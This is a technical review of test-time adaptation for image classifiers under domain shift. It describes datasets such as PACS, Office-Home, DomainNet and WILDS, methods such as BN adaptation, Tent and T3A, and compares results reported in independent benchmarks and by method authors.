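# Test-time adaptation on DomainNet, Office-Home, PACS and WILDS

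## The datasets and how a model adapts without labels

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning techniques that change a trained model while it is in use. In image classification, a network has usually learned from labeled images and now receives unlabeled images of another kind, such as drawings instead of photographs, or pictures from a wildlife camera in a forest that had no training cameras. Its accuracy tends to fall. The training data may also be unavailable. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) notes that a developer may distribute a model without its data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. Adaptation then relies on the trained network, known as the source model, and the unlabeled test images.

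*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) describes the problem as one in which training images x and labels y come from one joint distribution p(x, y), while test images and their unseen labels come from another. Most methods assume a special case, covariate shift, in which the images look different but the right label for a given image stays the same. Fewer methods allow for label shift, a change in how often each class occurs. A "domain" is a group of images from the same source, which may be a drawing style, a camera, a hospital, or a region and year.

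The field has recently expanded beyond test-time adaptation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places it within a wider category, test-time learning, which also includes systems that update a memory or a prompt from feedback during use. Within that category, adaptation covers robustness when the data shift.

### Neighboring settings

In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) define domain generalization as learning a model from several training domains that works on an unseen domain, without access to any labeled or unlabeled examples from that domain. The model stays fixed after training. Test-time adaptation starts from the same kind of model but uses the test images to adapt it as they arrive.

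Source-free domain adaptation also works without the training data, but it assumes that the whole unlabeled target set is available before the first prediction, and it typically trains on that set for several passes. This is unrealistic for some uses. *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (Wu, Chi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newly installed wildlife camera, whose operator would like an adapted model after a few images. In the paper's setting, the model adapts once, on that small sample, and then stays fixed.

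Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, sort methods by what carries over from one batch of test images to the next:

- Episodic adaptation (their "test-time batch adaptation") starts from the source model for every batch, so that any damage ends with the batch.
- Online adaptation starts from the parameters that the previous batch left behind. Useful changes accumulate, and so do mistakes.
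- Offline adaptation (their "test-time domain adaptation") trains on the whole target set for several epochs and only then predicts.

Papers use these names inconsistently. Wu and colleagues use "test-time domain adaptation" for their few-image setting, while Yu and colleagues use it for nearly the opposite. The offline setting also has a built-in advantage, since the last image in the set can influence the prediction on the first. Online and offline scores therefore can't be ranked together, even when the method has the same name in both settings.

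### Datasets of drawing styles

PACS is named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, and ordinary deep networks already handled much of the difference between cameras. They kept the seven classes that several existing image collections shared: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The dataset holds 9,991 images, which *Fuse and Attend* (2022) breaks down into 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. That is an average of about 240 photos and 560 sketches per class. The usual protocol, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it, is to train on three domains, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and test on the fourth. The metric is plain accuracy.

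Office-Home has more classes and fewer images for each. In *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) collected around 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains: Art, Clipart, Product (objects without a background, taken from Amazon) and Real-World (ordinary photographs). Yu and colleagues count 2,427, 4,365, 4,439 and 4,357 images respectively, or 15,588 in total. Venkateswara and colleagues report an average of around 70 images per category and a maximum of 99. These figures make sense only within a single domain, because 15,588 images over 65 classes and four domains come to about 60 each. The smallest class has 15 images in Art, 23 in Real-World, 38 in Product and 39 in Clipart. The classes are therefore moderately uneven, with the largest at most six or seven times the size of the smallest, but much less so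 than in wildlife-camera datasets. Evaluation normally trains on one domain and tests on another, covers all twelve ordered pairs, and again reports accuracy.

DomainNet is much larger, with 345 classes in six domains (clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real and sketch). Peng, Huang and colleagues introduced it in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) because they wanted a benchmark that existing methods had not already saturated. For every domain except quickdraw, they entered the class name and domain name into image search engines, downloaded 1.2 million results and hired 20 annotators to filter them. They kept an image only if both annotators assigned to it agreed, which left about 423,500 images. The quickdraw images come from an online drawing game, with exactly 500 per class and 172,500 in all. Quickdraw is the only domain balanced by design; the others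 average around 150 images per class (clipart, infograph), 220 (painting, sketch) and 510 (real). The paper gives inconsistent totals for the dataset. The counts above add up to 596,000, which matches the "about 0.6 million" in the abstract, but the paper's comparison table lists 569,010.

Many adaptation studies use DomainNet126, a reduced version with 126 of the classes and four of the domains, leaving out infograph and quickdraw. Yu and colleagues count 145,145 images in it: 18,703 clipart images, 31,502 paintings, 70,358 real photographs and 24,582 sketches. Nearly half of the subset is therefore photographs. Accuracy on DomainNet126 is not comparable with accuracy on the full dataset, because the label set is easier and two of the original styles are missing.

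### Field data: WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue in *WILDS* that few deployed systems face the kind of shift these benchmarks test, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs, although such shifts make for clean experiments. They add that robustness to one type of shift may not carry over to another. Their benchmark collects ten datasets in which the shift comes from the application itself, five of which matter for image adaptation.

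iWildCam contains 203,029 pictures from camera traps, static cameras that heat or motion sets off. The model has to name one of 182 animal species. The dataset spans 323 cameras, and 48 of these serve only for the final test. Koh and colleagues list what varies from camera to camera: illumination, color, angle, background, vegetation, and the relative frequency of the animals. The last item means that a new camera brings label shift along with the change in appearance, whether or not the adaptation method allows for it.

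FMoW (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Each domain is a combination of year and region, with 16 years and five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe, Oceania). Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later, so the model must handle new construction. Both periods cover the same regions, but there are far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas.

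In Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a 96-by-96-pixel patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumor, in slides from a hospital outside the training set. The classes are balanced, and earlier work on similar data suggests that differences in staining are the main source of variation. RxRx1 contains fluorescence microscope images of cells, and the model has to recognize which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The domains are 51 experimental batches, 33 of them in the training set, and each training batch contains one sample for every class. In PovertyMap, the model predicts an index of household assets from satellite images of countries outside the training set. Because the index is a number and there are no classes, methods that work on class probabilities can't be used.

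| Dataset | Classes | Domains | Images | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 4 styles | 9,991 | accuracy |
| Office-Home | 65 | 4 styles | 15,588 | accuracy |
| DomainNet | 345 | 6 styles | about 0.6 million | accuracy |
| DomainNet126 | 126 | 4 styles | 145,145 | accuracy |
| iWildCam | 182 | 323 cameras | 203,029 | macro F1 |
| FMoW | 62 | 16 years × 5 regions | 523,846 | worst-region accuracy |
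| Camelyon17 | 2 | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | accuracy |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 | 51 experimental batches | 125,510 | accuracy |
| PovertyMap | none (regression) | 23 countries × urban/rural | 19,669 | lower of urban and rural correlation |

### Macro F1 and worst-region accuracy

Accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly. On iWildCam this would mostly measure the common animals, and Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because ecologists care most about the rare and endangered ones. For a single class, let TP be the number of images correctly given that label, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number of images of the class that the model missed. Then

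F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

and macro F1 is the plain average of this score over the classes. A species with a handful of pictures weighs as much as one with thousands.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a camera takes 100 pictures, 90 of deer and 10 of ocelots. The source model labels 80 of the deer and 8 of the ocelots correctly, and labels each remaining animal as the other species. After adaptation, the model labels every picture "deer".

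| | Accuracy | F1, deer | F1, ocelot | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 88% | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Adapted model | 90% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Adaptation raised accuracy slightly but sharply lowered macro F1, which is the more useful measure if the camera is there to count ocelots. The adapted model in the example is also a small case of collapse, in which a model assigns nearly everything to one class or a few. Collapse is easy to notice on balanced data because accuracy falls sharply, but on imbalanced data like these it can look like an improvement.

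The main metric for FMoW is worst-region accuracy, which is the accuracy in whichever region the model does worst. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model reaches 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, so its score is 32.8%. If adaptation improves every region except the weakest, average accuracy can rise while this metric stays the same.

### Batch normalization and BN adaptation

The simplest adaptation methods work on the batch-normalization layers that many convolutional networks contain. Such a layer treats each channel (each feature map) separately. If z is a value in the channel, the output is

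z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β,

where μ is the mean of the channel, σ its standard deviation, γ a learned scale and β a learned shift. In practice the divisor is √(σ² + ε), with a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. During training μ and σ come from the current batch, while the layer also keeps running averages of them. An ordinary deployed network uses these stored averages, which describe the training data.

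BN adaptation replaces μ and σ with the values of the current test batch and leaves γ, β and every other weight unchanged. Yu and colleagues call it PredBN, and it is also commonly called "test-time BN". Suppose a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on training photographs, but has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on a batch of sketches. With the stored values, an activation of 7 becomes (7 − 2)/1 = 5, far outside the range that the next layer received in training. With the batch values, it becomes (7 − 5)/2 = 1, which is within that range. The correction needs no labels or gradients. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, it raises accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs by 10 to 23 points.

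This step assumes that the mean and spread of a channel reflect the style of the images rather than their content. The assumption holds best when a batch is large and contains a typical mixture of classes. Yu and colleagues use batches of 64, which is enough for about nine images of each class on PACS but too few to include all 65 classes of Office-Home. Small batches also make the estimates noisy. One remedy, PredBN+, blends the stored statistics with those of the test batch. Wu and colleagues instead keep the stored μ and σ unchanged and adapt only γ and β.

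### Tent

Tent adds learning to BN adaptation. Since there are no labels to learn from, Wang and colleagues use the confidence of the predictions, which they measure by Shannon entropy. If the model gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

with the sum running over all classes. On PACS a model that spreads its probability evenly over the seven classes has the highest possible entropy, log 7 ≈ 1.95 in natural logarithms. If it puts 0.94 on "dog" and 0.01 on each of the others, the entropy is about 0.33, and complete certainty brings it to zero. The true label appears nowhere in the formula, so a confident mistake scores exactly as well as a confident correct answer.

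Tent trains only the normalization layers' affine parameters, γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network. It first discards the stored μ and σ. Each online step then runs as follows.

1. The batch passes forward through the network. Each normalization layer in turn computes μ and σ from the batch and standardizes with them, then applies the current γ and β.
2. The class probabilities at the end of this pass are the predictions for the batch.
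3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction and averages over the batch.
4. A backward pass gives the gradient of the average entropy with respect to γ and β in every layer and channel, and the optimizer moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. All other weights stay fixed.
5. The next batch arrives and passes through the network with the new γ and β.

Each update comes after the prediction on its own batch, so it can only help later batches unless the user runs a second forward pass. Without that pass, the first batch of an online run gets only BN adaptation, and so does every batch in episodic Tent, which resets the model after each one. Offline Tent first updates on the test set and then repeats inference over it. Vision transformers have no batch-normalization layers, so Yu and colleagues train the scale and shift of layer normalization instead. Layer normalization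 standardizes each input by itself, so there are no batch statistics to replace.

Wang and colleagues support the idea that lower entropy means fewer errors with a correlation. On corrupted versions of the CIFAR-100 photographs, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. Minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all probability to whatever class already leads. To avoid this, they optimize a whole batch at once over parameters that all its images share. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach but does not exclude it, because a network that labels all 64 images in a batch "dog" with full certainty has an average entropy of zero. Niu and colleagues list collapse under severe shift or label shift among the known failures of entropy methods, together with the reinforcement of confident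 mistakes. They also state that these methods need a source model whose confidence remains reasonably well calibrated on the new images.

The original experiments used corrupted photographs, digits, street scenes and a benchmark that goes from synthetic to real images, but none of the datasets described above. The image-classification runs also shuffled the test data, so classes arrived well mixed, which would rarely happen with a single wildlife camera. In one digit experiment, a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) had to read house numbers in street photographs (SVHN), and Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% without adaptation to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues concluded that a shift this hard still called for joint training on source and target data.

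### T3A

T3A (test-time template adjuster) changes only the final classifier, without backpropagation, and leaves the feature extractor untouched. It starts with one prototype per class, which is the classifier's weight vector for that class. T3A adds each test image's feature vector to a collection for the class the model predicts, and keeps only the vectors in each collection whose predictions have the lowest entropy. It then averages each collection to get that class's new prototype and assigns the image to the class whose prototype best matches its features.

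T3A does not change the normalization layers, so it avoids the problem of unrepresentative batch statistics, and it runs on any network that ends in a linear classifier. It does not change the features either, so if those of a sketched horse and a sketched dog already overlap, moving the prototypes will not separate them. It also shares a weakness with Tent because it fills its collections according to the model's own predictions, and a confident wrong prediction shifts the prototype for every image that follows.

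## Independent comparisons on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet

Most comparisons of adaptation methods come from researchers who are proposing a new one, and each group uses its own source model and settings. In 2023, two groups that were not promoting a new method each tested many existing ones under a single protocol. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark that includes PACS and Office-Home, and Yu and colleagues covered Office-Home and DomainNet126. Both groups had ties to methods they tested. Yuejiang Liu, a co-author of the TTAB paper, had earlier published an extension of TTT. Jian Liang, a co-author of the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, is the first author of SHOT, which performs well in that benchmark.

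### Error rates with the best possible settings

Zhao and colleagues used the same source network for all methods on each dataset. They optimized every method using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, ran three random seeds, and averaged the error over the test domains. They chose the settings using the test labels, which is called oracle selection. Each method took up to 50 adaptation steps per batch, or 25 on large datasets. They scored the model against the true labels after every step and kept the best version. In online runs, they carried that version over to the next batch and also searched for the learning rate and number of steps that gave the best overall result.

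The scores therefore estimate what a method could achieve with ideal settings, which a user without labels can't find. A separate tuning experiment in the paper shows how much a bad choice hurts performance. BN adaptation and T3A are exceptions, because a user could reproduce their results without target labels. BN adaptation has no steps to choose between, and for T3A the researchers set the number of stored feature vectors on data from the training domains.

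Besides BN adaptation, Tent and T3A, the comparison includes these methods:

- SHOT trains the feature extractor so that each prediction becomes confident while the predictions as a whole stay spread over the classes. It also trains on its own confident predictions as if they were labels (pseudo-labels).
- SAR is a version of Tent that skips images with very uncertain predictions and looks for weights that still work well after small changes.
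- TTT needs a source model that has also learned to recognize how far an image has been rotated. It keeps training on that task with the test images.
- NOTE adjusts normalization image by image, for streams in which neighboring images resemble each other.
- CoTTA updates all weights to match the predictions of a slowly changing copy of the model, and randomly resets some weights to their source values.
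- MEMO makes many altered copies of an image and lowers the entropy of the average prediction over them.

The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Method | PACS, episodic | PACS, online | Office-Home, episodic | Office-Home, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| BN adaptation | 27.6 | – | 39.6 | – |
| Tent | 26.1 | 22.7 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
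| SAR | 26.2 | 22.7 | 38.1 | 37.9 |
| T3A | – | 31.0 | – | 35.7 |
| SHOT | 22.0 | 17.8 | 35.9 | 35.5 |
| TTT | 25.3 | 26.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| NOTE | 32.0 | 27.7 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| CoTTA | 28.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 | 52.9 |
| MEMO | 39.4 | 75.5 | 37.6 | 91.3 |

On PACS, BN adaptation alone removes 11.9 points of error, or 30% of the source model's mistakes. Online Tent removes 16.8 points, and online SHOT removes 21.7, which is more than half of the mistakes. These gains are comparable to those in the same study on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two standard photo collections with added noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage. BN adaptation lowers the error by 16.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 10.1 on ImageNet-C. Simple methods can therefore sometimes adapt to a change of drawing style.

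On Office-Home the source model starts from almost the same error, but BN adaptation raises it by 0.4 points and online Tent lowers it by only 1.6. SHOT lowers it most, by 3.7 points, followed by T3A at 3.5. T3A is well ahead of BN adaptation here but well behind it on PACS.

MEMO is meant to reset the model after each image, and in this episodic use it slightly lowers the error on Office-Home. When Zhao and colleagues let the changes to the model accumulate, the error rose to 91.3%, not far from the 98.5% expected from random guessing among 65 equally common classes. It rose even though they used the true labels to pick the best version of the model for each batch. A version that suits the current batch can still be a bad starting point for the next one.

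CoTTA helps on PACS but adds about 14 points of error on Office-Home. In Zhao and colleagues' table, online CoTTA's error averages 41.6% over CIFAR-10-C, Office-Home, PACS and CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs for the CIFAR-10 classes), compared with 34.0% for the source model. This contradicts their statement that every method except online MEMO improves the average over these datasets.

### The weak source model on PACS

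The PACS source model's error of 39.5% is high for a dataset with seven classes. The Office-Home source model has the same error rate, but with 65 classes and far fewer images of each. If the PACS model is unusually weak, adapting it may produce larger gains than usual.

Zhao and colleagues trained their source models with ordinary random crops and flips and with rotation prediction as a second task, which TTT requires. They do not state which domains they trained on. Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) reused the trained networks from TTAB in a later benchmark, *BoTTA*, and describe the one for PACS as pre-trained on the Photo domain. In another experiment they adapt from Sketch to Art. This suggests that Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model on each domain, not on three domains together as is usual for PACS. A model trained only on photographs would not have seen drawings before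 test time, which would explain the high error.

Other experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model with more varied training would gain less from adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, they compared source models trained with ordinary augmentation and with two stronger schemes, AugMix and PixMix, which blend altered or unrelated pictures into the training images. The stronger schemes made the source model much more robust, so adaptation added only a little, but fully trained models that used them still reached the highest accuracy after adaptation. Training on three drawing styles also adds variety, so it might shrink the gain on PACS while improving the final result. However, the augmentation experiment did not include PACS, so this extrapolates from results on corrupted photographs.

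Single-domain training can't fully explain the large gains. Yu and colleagues also trained on one domain at a time for Office-Home, but BN adaptation and Tent gained little there. The starting error was about 40%, which left as much room for improvement as on the dataset with large gains.

### Accuracy on Office-Home and DomainNet126

Yu and colleagues tested 13 methods on all twelve source–target pairs of each dataset, with batches of 64 for most of the online and episodic methods. They chose each method's settings by a grid search on one pair per dataset (Art to Clipart for Office-Home, Clipart to Painting for DomainNet126) and reused those settings for the other eleven. This requires labels for one target domain, but is much closer to real use than selecting the best version for every batch.

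The next table gives their average accuracies in percent. "Blended BN" is PredBN+ with batches of 64. EATA extends Tent by filtering out unreliable images, as SAR does, and by keeping the weights close to those of the source model. The last six rows give offline results.

| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet126 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.8 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 18.2 |
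| BN adaptation | 59.3 | 59.0 | 79.0 | 31.7 |
| Blended BN | 60.9 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 33.7 |
| Tent | 61.7 | 60.5 | 79.8 | 43.8 |
| T3A | 63.8 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 18.1 |
| CoTTA | 60.5 | 61.0 | 80.7 | 38.9 |
| EATA | 60.7 | 60.9 | 81.5 | 48.3 |
| SAR | 60.3 | 60.2 | 82.0 | 45.9 |
| SHOT, offline | 69.4 | 67.7 | 80.8 | 45.1 |
| NRC, offline | 69.6 | 65.8 | 82.1 | 32.1 |
| AdaContrast, offline | 67.6 | 69.2 | 84.2 | 27.5 |
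| Tent, ten passes | 62.8 | 58.4 | 81.7 | 44.9 |
| T3A, ten passes | 64.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 19.4 |
| CoTTA, ten passes | 61.3 | 66.3 | 84.1 | 46.6 |

On Office-Home, the two benchmarks report similar results for the simple methods, even though they choose settings differently. BN adaptation loses 0.4 points in one and 0.5 in the other, online Tent gains 1.6 and 1.9, and T3A gains 3.5 and 4.0. The small gains are therefore unlikely to result from one group's poor tuning. The results differ much more for CoTTA, which loses 13.7 points in its online form in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark and gains 0.7 in Yu and colleagues'. The source models and optimization settings differed, and neither paper isolates the cause.

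A method's ranking on corrupted images is a poor guide to how well it will work on drawings. BN adaptation raises accuracy by 22.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13.5 on ImageNet-C, but by only 2.3 on DomainNet126. Methods that build on it, such as Tent and SAR, show much of the same difference. T3A, by contrast, is the best online method on both style datasets, but it leaves accuracy on ImageNet-C unchanged and lowers it on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 53.6% to 37.7%.

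The comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of shift, because Yu and colleagues used a different network for each corruption dataset and applied the corruptions at their highest severity. On ImageNet-C the source model classifies fewer than one in five images correctly, which leaves more room for improvement than on Office-Home.

Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons for T3A's success on drawings. T3A does not depend on BN adaptation, so it does not suffer when BN adaptation fails. Their network for these datasets also adds a bottleneck layer before the classifier, which may give T3A more informative features. Since Zhao and colleagues found nearly the same gain on Office-Home and mention no such layer, the first reason looks more important. But it only explains why T3A avoids harm, not why moving the class prototypes helps on drawings and hurts on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

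### Differences between source–target pairs

In the averages, gains on some pairs are partly cancelled by losses on others. The table below, computed from the accuracies Yu and colleagues report for each pair, gives each method's smallest and largest change from the source model, in percentage points, and the number of pairs on which it lowered accuracy.

| Method | Office-Home, range | Pairs with a loss | DomainNet126, range | Pairs with a loss |
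|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN adaptation | −5.2 to +2.3 | 7 of 12 | −2.5 to +8.7 | 4 of 12 |
| Blended BN | −0.2 to +3.5 | 1 of 12 | +0.1 to +9.2 | 0 of 12 |
| Tent | −2.4 to +6.2 | 3 of 12 | −1.0 to +9.0 | 1 of 12 |
| T3A | 0.0 to +7.6 | 0 of 12 | +1.1 to +7.3 | 0 of 12 |
| NRC, offline | +3.9 to +13.6 | 0 of 12 | +5.1 to +15.1 | 0 of 12 |

On Office-Home, BN adaptation lowers accuracy on all three targets when the model is trained on Art, with the largest drop on Art to Product (65.6% to 60.4%). Tent also lowers accuracy on Art to Product, by 2.4 points, but raises it by 6.2 points on Real-World to Clipart. Its average gain is 3.7 points over the six pairs that include Clipart and 0.2 points over the other six. Clipart images are simplified drawings with flat colors and differ more in style from the other three domains than those do from one another, so Tent seems to help most where the difference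 in style is greatest.

DomainNet126 appears to follow the same pattern, but the column labels for models trained on photographs and on sketches are probably swapped in its table. As printed, a model trained on sketches recognizes only 47.8% of photographs, while a model trained on photographs recognizes 60.0% of sketches. Models trained on clipart or paintings, by contrast, do best on photographs (62.0% and 74.9%) and much worse on sketches (50.5% and 48.2%). The adapted models show the same reversal. A swap would not affect the averages or ranges.

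If the columns are indeed exchanged, BN adaptation improves models trained on sketches by 6.6 points on average and makes those trained on photographs 0.9 points worse. A network trained on mostly colorless line drawings would plausibly store statistics that are very unsuitable for photographs and paintings. As printed, the table attributes the large gain to the photograph-trained models instead. It would be safer to check single pairs from the table against another source before quoting them.

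### Do the normalization statistics shift?

Yu and colleagues suggest that BN adaptation may give weak results because a change of style only slightly alters the means and variances in the batch-normalization layers, leaving little to correct, whereas corruptions alter them strongly. They report no measurements of these statistics alongside this explanation. One could test it by passing images from the source and target domains through the source network and comparing μ and σ in each channel.

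Their own results only partly fit this explanation. Replacing the statistics changes accuracy by anywhere from a 5-point loss to a gain of almost 9 points, depending on the pair, but it should hardly change the predictions if the statistics were nearly the same. The 11.9-point gain on PACS is also hard to reconcile with the idea that style leaves the statistics nearly unchanged.

A second possibility is that BN adaptation both helps and harms accuracy on Office-Home, and the two effects roughly cancel. The harm would come from noisy statistics in batches that miss some of the 65 classes. Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence of such harm on CIFAR-10.1, where BN adaptation raises the error from 12.8% to 19.0%. That dataset has little shift to correct, because its collectors tried to match the original CIFAR-10 photographs as closely as possible.

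The results for blended BN support the same conclusion. Its estimates are steadier, and it beats full replacement by 1.6 points on Office-Home and 1.4 on DomainNet126. Across all 24 pairs, its worst result is a loss of 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10-C, where the correction gains over 22 points, blending adds almost nothing. Yu and colleagues' explanation may still be partly right, since a smaller shift would leave a smaller benefit to offset the harm from noisy estimates. But their figures don't show that the shift is small, and they are at least as consistent with a useful correction that small batches spoil.

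### Online and offline adaptation

Even a perfect correction of the statistics would leave the features unchanged. The offline methods change the features and gain far more. On Office-Home, NRC reaches 69.6%, 9.8 points above the source model. On DomainNet126, AdaContrast reaches 69.2%, a gain of 12.5 points, and improves every pair by 3.8 to 18.1 points. The unlabeled drawings thus contain much usable information that online methods fail to extract.

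NRC assumes that images with similar features usually belong to the same class, and trains the network to give neighboring images consistent predictions. AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels with contrastive learning, which brings the features of two altered copies of an image closer together and pushes those of different images apart. Both need many images to compare. An online method receives them 64 at a time, so a pass over an Office-Home domain takes only 38 to 70 batches, and the method must predict on the first batches before it has learned much.

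Repeated passes alone do not produce the offline gains. Yu and colleagues also ran the online methods over the test set ten times. Tent's accuracy rose by 1.1 points on Office-Home but fell by 2.1 on DomainNet126. For models trained on clipart and tested on photographs, it dropped from 64.1% after one pass to 57.2% after ten, below the unadapted model's 62.0%. The extra passes probably reinforced Tent's high-confidence errors. CoTTA, which updates all weights, rose from 61.0% to 66.3% on DomainNet126 with ten passes but gained less than a point on Office-Home.

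Online SHOT lowers the Office-Home error by 3.7 points in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, even with oracle selection, while offline SHOT raises accuracy by 9.6 points in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, from almost the same starting accuracy. Access to the whole test set probably explains much of the difference, but the two versions also produce pseudo-labels differently. Zhao and colleagues assign a pseudo-label whenever the model's confidence exceeds 0.9, while the offline version refines its pseudo-labels by clustering the features of the full dataset.

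The offline advantage doesn't extend to all corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, EATA reaches 48.3% in a single pass, ahead of SHOT at 45.1% and far ahead of NRC and AdaContrast. When much of the accuracy loss comes from the normalization statistics, a few batches may be enough to correct them. On drawings, more of the loss seems to come from the features, and learning better features takes more images and more training.

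### Newer comparisons

Danilowski and colleagues revisited PACS in 2025 under the constraints of phones and other small devices. In their benchmark, a network adapts to a limited number of images and then stays frozen. It classifies the rest of the domain without computing normalization statistics from each new test batch. They acknowledge that these conditions produce lower accuracies than other studies report.

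A model trained on photographs was adapted to paintings, cartoons and sketches. SHOT multiplied the source model's accuracy by up to 2.05, and SAR by at most 1.06. A factor of 2.05 is possible only if the source model classified fewer than half of the images correctly in at least one domain, which again shows that these starting models are weak. With 128 images for adaptation, the best factor was 1.17.

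SAR does much better on PACS in TTAB, where it raises average accuracy from 60.5% to 77.3%. The two studies differ in several ways, including oracle selection and the amount of data. One likely reason for the gap is that BN adaptation supplies 11.9 of SAR's 16.8 points of improvement in TTAB, and Danilowski and colleagues do not let the network recompute its statistics on the images it has to classify. If that explains the gap, the PACS gains of SAR and Tent depend on fresh batches throughout use, whereas SHOT's changes to the feature extractor remain after the network is frozen.

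Danilowski and colleagues also limited the classes available for adaptation, because a user might photograph only a few kinds of object. They adapted a model from sketches to paintings with 124 images per class, then tested it on all seven classes. SHOT reached 46.4% after adapting to two classes and 68% after six. Tent and SAR did not improve on the source model. Because the number of images grew with the number of classes, the experiment can't separate their effects.

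Other 2025 papers test more methods and networks on these datasets, but each does so to introduce a new method. *Test-time Correlation Alignment* (2025) compares its method with ten others on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, using a vision transformer as well as convolutional networks. The results for one version of its method combine it with the best competing method. *FRET* (2025) covers PACS and Office-Home and tunes every method separately for its highest accuracy. This treats the methods equally, but if the tuning used the test labels, the results are upper bounds like those of Zhao and colleagues.

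The starting models have also improved. *COLA* (2025) adapts CLIP, which was trained on a very large collection of captioned images that probably included drawings as well as photographs. On PACS, the method improves on its baseline by 2.4 points with a convolutional network and by 1.9 with a vision transformer, a fraction of the gains in TTAB. All the methods compared do very well on PACS, which *COLA* attributes to the dataset's few, clearly different classes with many images each. The paper describes Office-Home as harder to adapt to because it has many classes with few images, and the simplified drawings in its Clipart domain as particularly difficult.

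## Results reported by the authors of adaptation methods

A paper that proposes an adaptation method normally includes a table comparing it with earlier methods, and the new method usually has the highest score. Xiao and Snoek's survey covers more than 400 recent papers, but independent benchmarks test only a small part of the field, so for most methods the only measurement is the table in the paper that proposed them.

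A score may be high because adaptation improved the network, or because the competing methods ran with settings that did not suit them. The authors may also have trained the network differently or chosen a stronger one, so that it was already ahead before adaptation. Comparing the same trained network before and after adaptation measures what adaptation adds. A lead over a competing method, or over an ordinarily trained network, can combine all of these effects.

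### T3A and Tent in the T3A paper

Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, introduced T3A and tested it with DomainBed, a widely used software suite for domain generalization. They used four datasets: PACS, Office-Home, VLCS (four collections of photographs with five classes) and TerraIncognita (wildlife-camera pictures from four sites). They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on three domains at a time and tested it on the fourth. They chose all settings using held-out images from the training domains, ran each experiment three times with different initial weights and data splits, and reported standard errors.

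T3A raised accuracy on PACS from 83.6 ± 0.9% to 85.3 ± 0.6% and on Office-Home from 66.4 ± 0.3% to 68.3 ± 0.1%. The text gives the PACS gain as 2.0 points in one passage and 1.7 in another; the table supports 1.7. The average gain over all four datasets was 1.5 points. This gain was significant at the 1% level in a paired test on 48 before-and-after comparisons, but the test pools the datasets, so it provides little evidence about PACS alone.

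When Iwasawa and Matsuo repeated ordinary training on PACS, they obtained a baseline 1.9 points below the 85.5% published with DomainBed. Their adapted model therefore scores slightly below the published unadapted one. The 1.7-point gain from adaptation is still a fair measurement, because both scores come from the same trained networks, but it can't be added to another group's baseline.

DomainBed removes the network's batch-normalization layers, so the original Tent cannot run on it. Iwasawa and Matsuo built two substitutes. Tent-C trains the final classifier to lower the entropy, and Tent-BN inserts one batch-normalization layer just before the classifier. Tent-C lowered accuracy to 82.3% on PACS and 65.7% on Office-Home, while Tent-BN raised it slightly, to 84.8% and 67.0%. When the source model was trained with CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains, Tent-BN and T3A both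 averaged 85.6% on PACS and 69.2% on Office-Home.

A second experiment kept the normalization layers, which allowed a comparison with Tent as Wang and colleagues designed it. The table gives percentage accuracy with standard errors. ResNet-18 is a smaller network in the same family.

| Method | PACS, ResNet-18 | PACS, ResNet-50 | Office-Home, ResNet-18 | Office-Home, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
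| Source model | 79.5 ± 0.4 | 84.1 ± 0.1 | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 66.9 ± 0.2 |
| BN adaptation | 82.7 ± 0.1 | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 62.0 ± 0.1 | 66.4 ± 0.1 |
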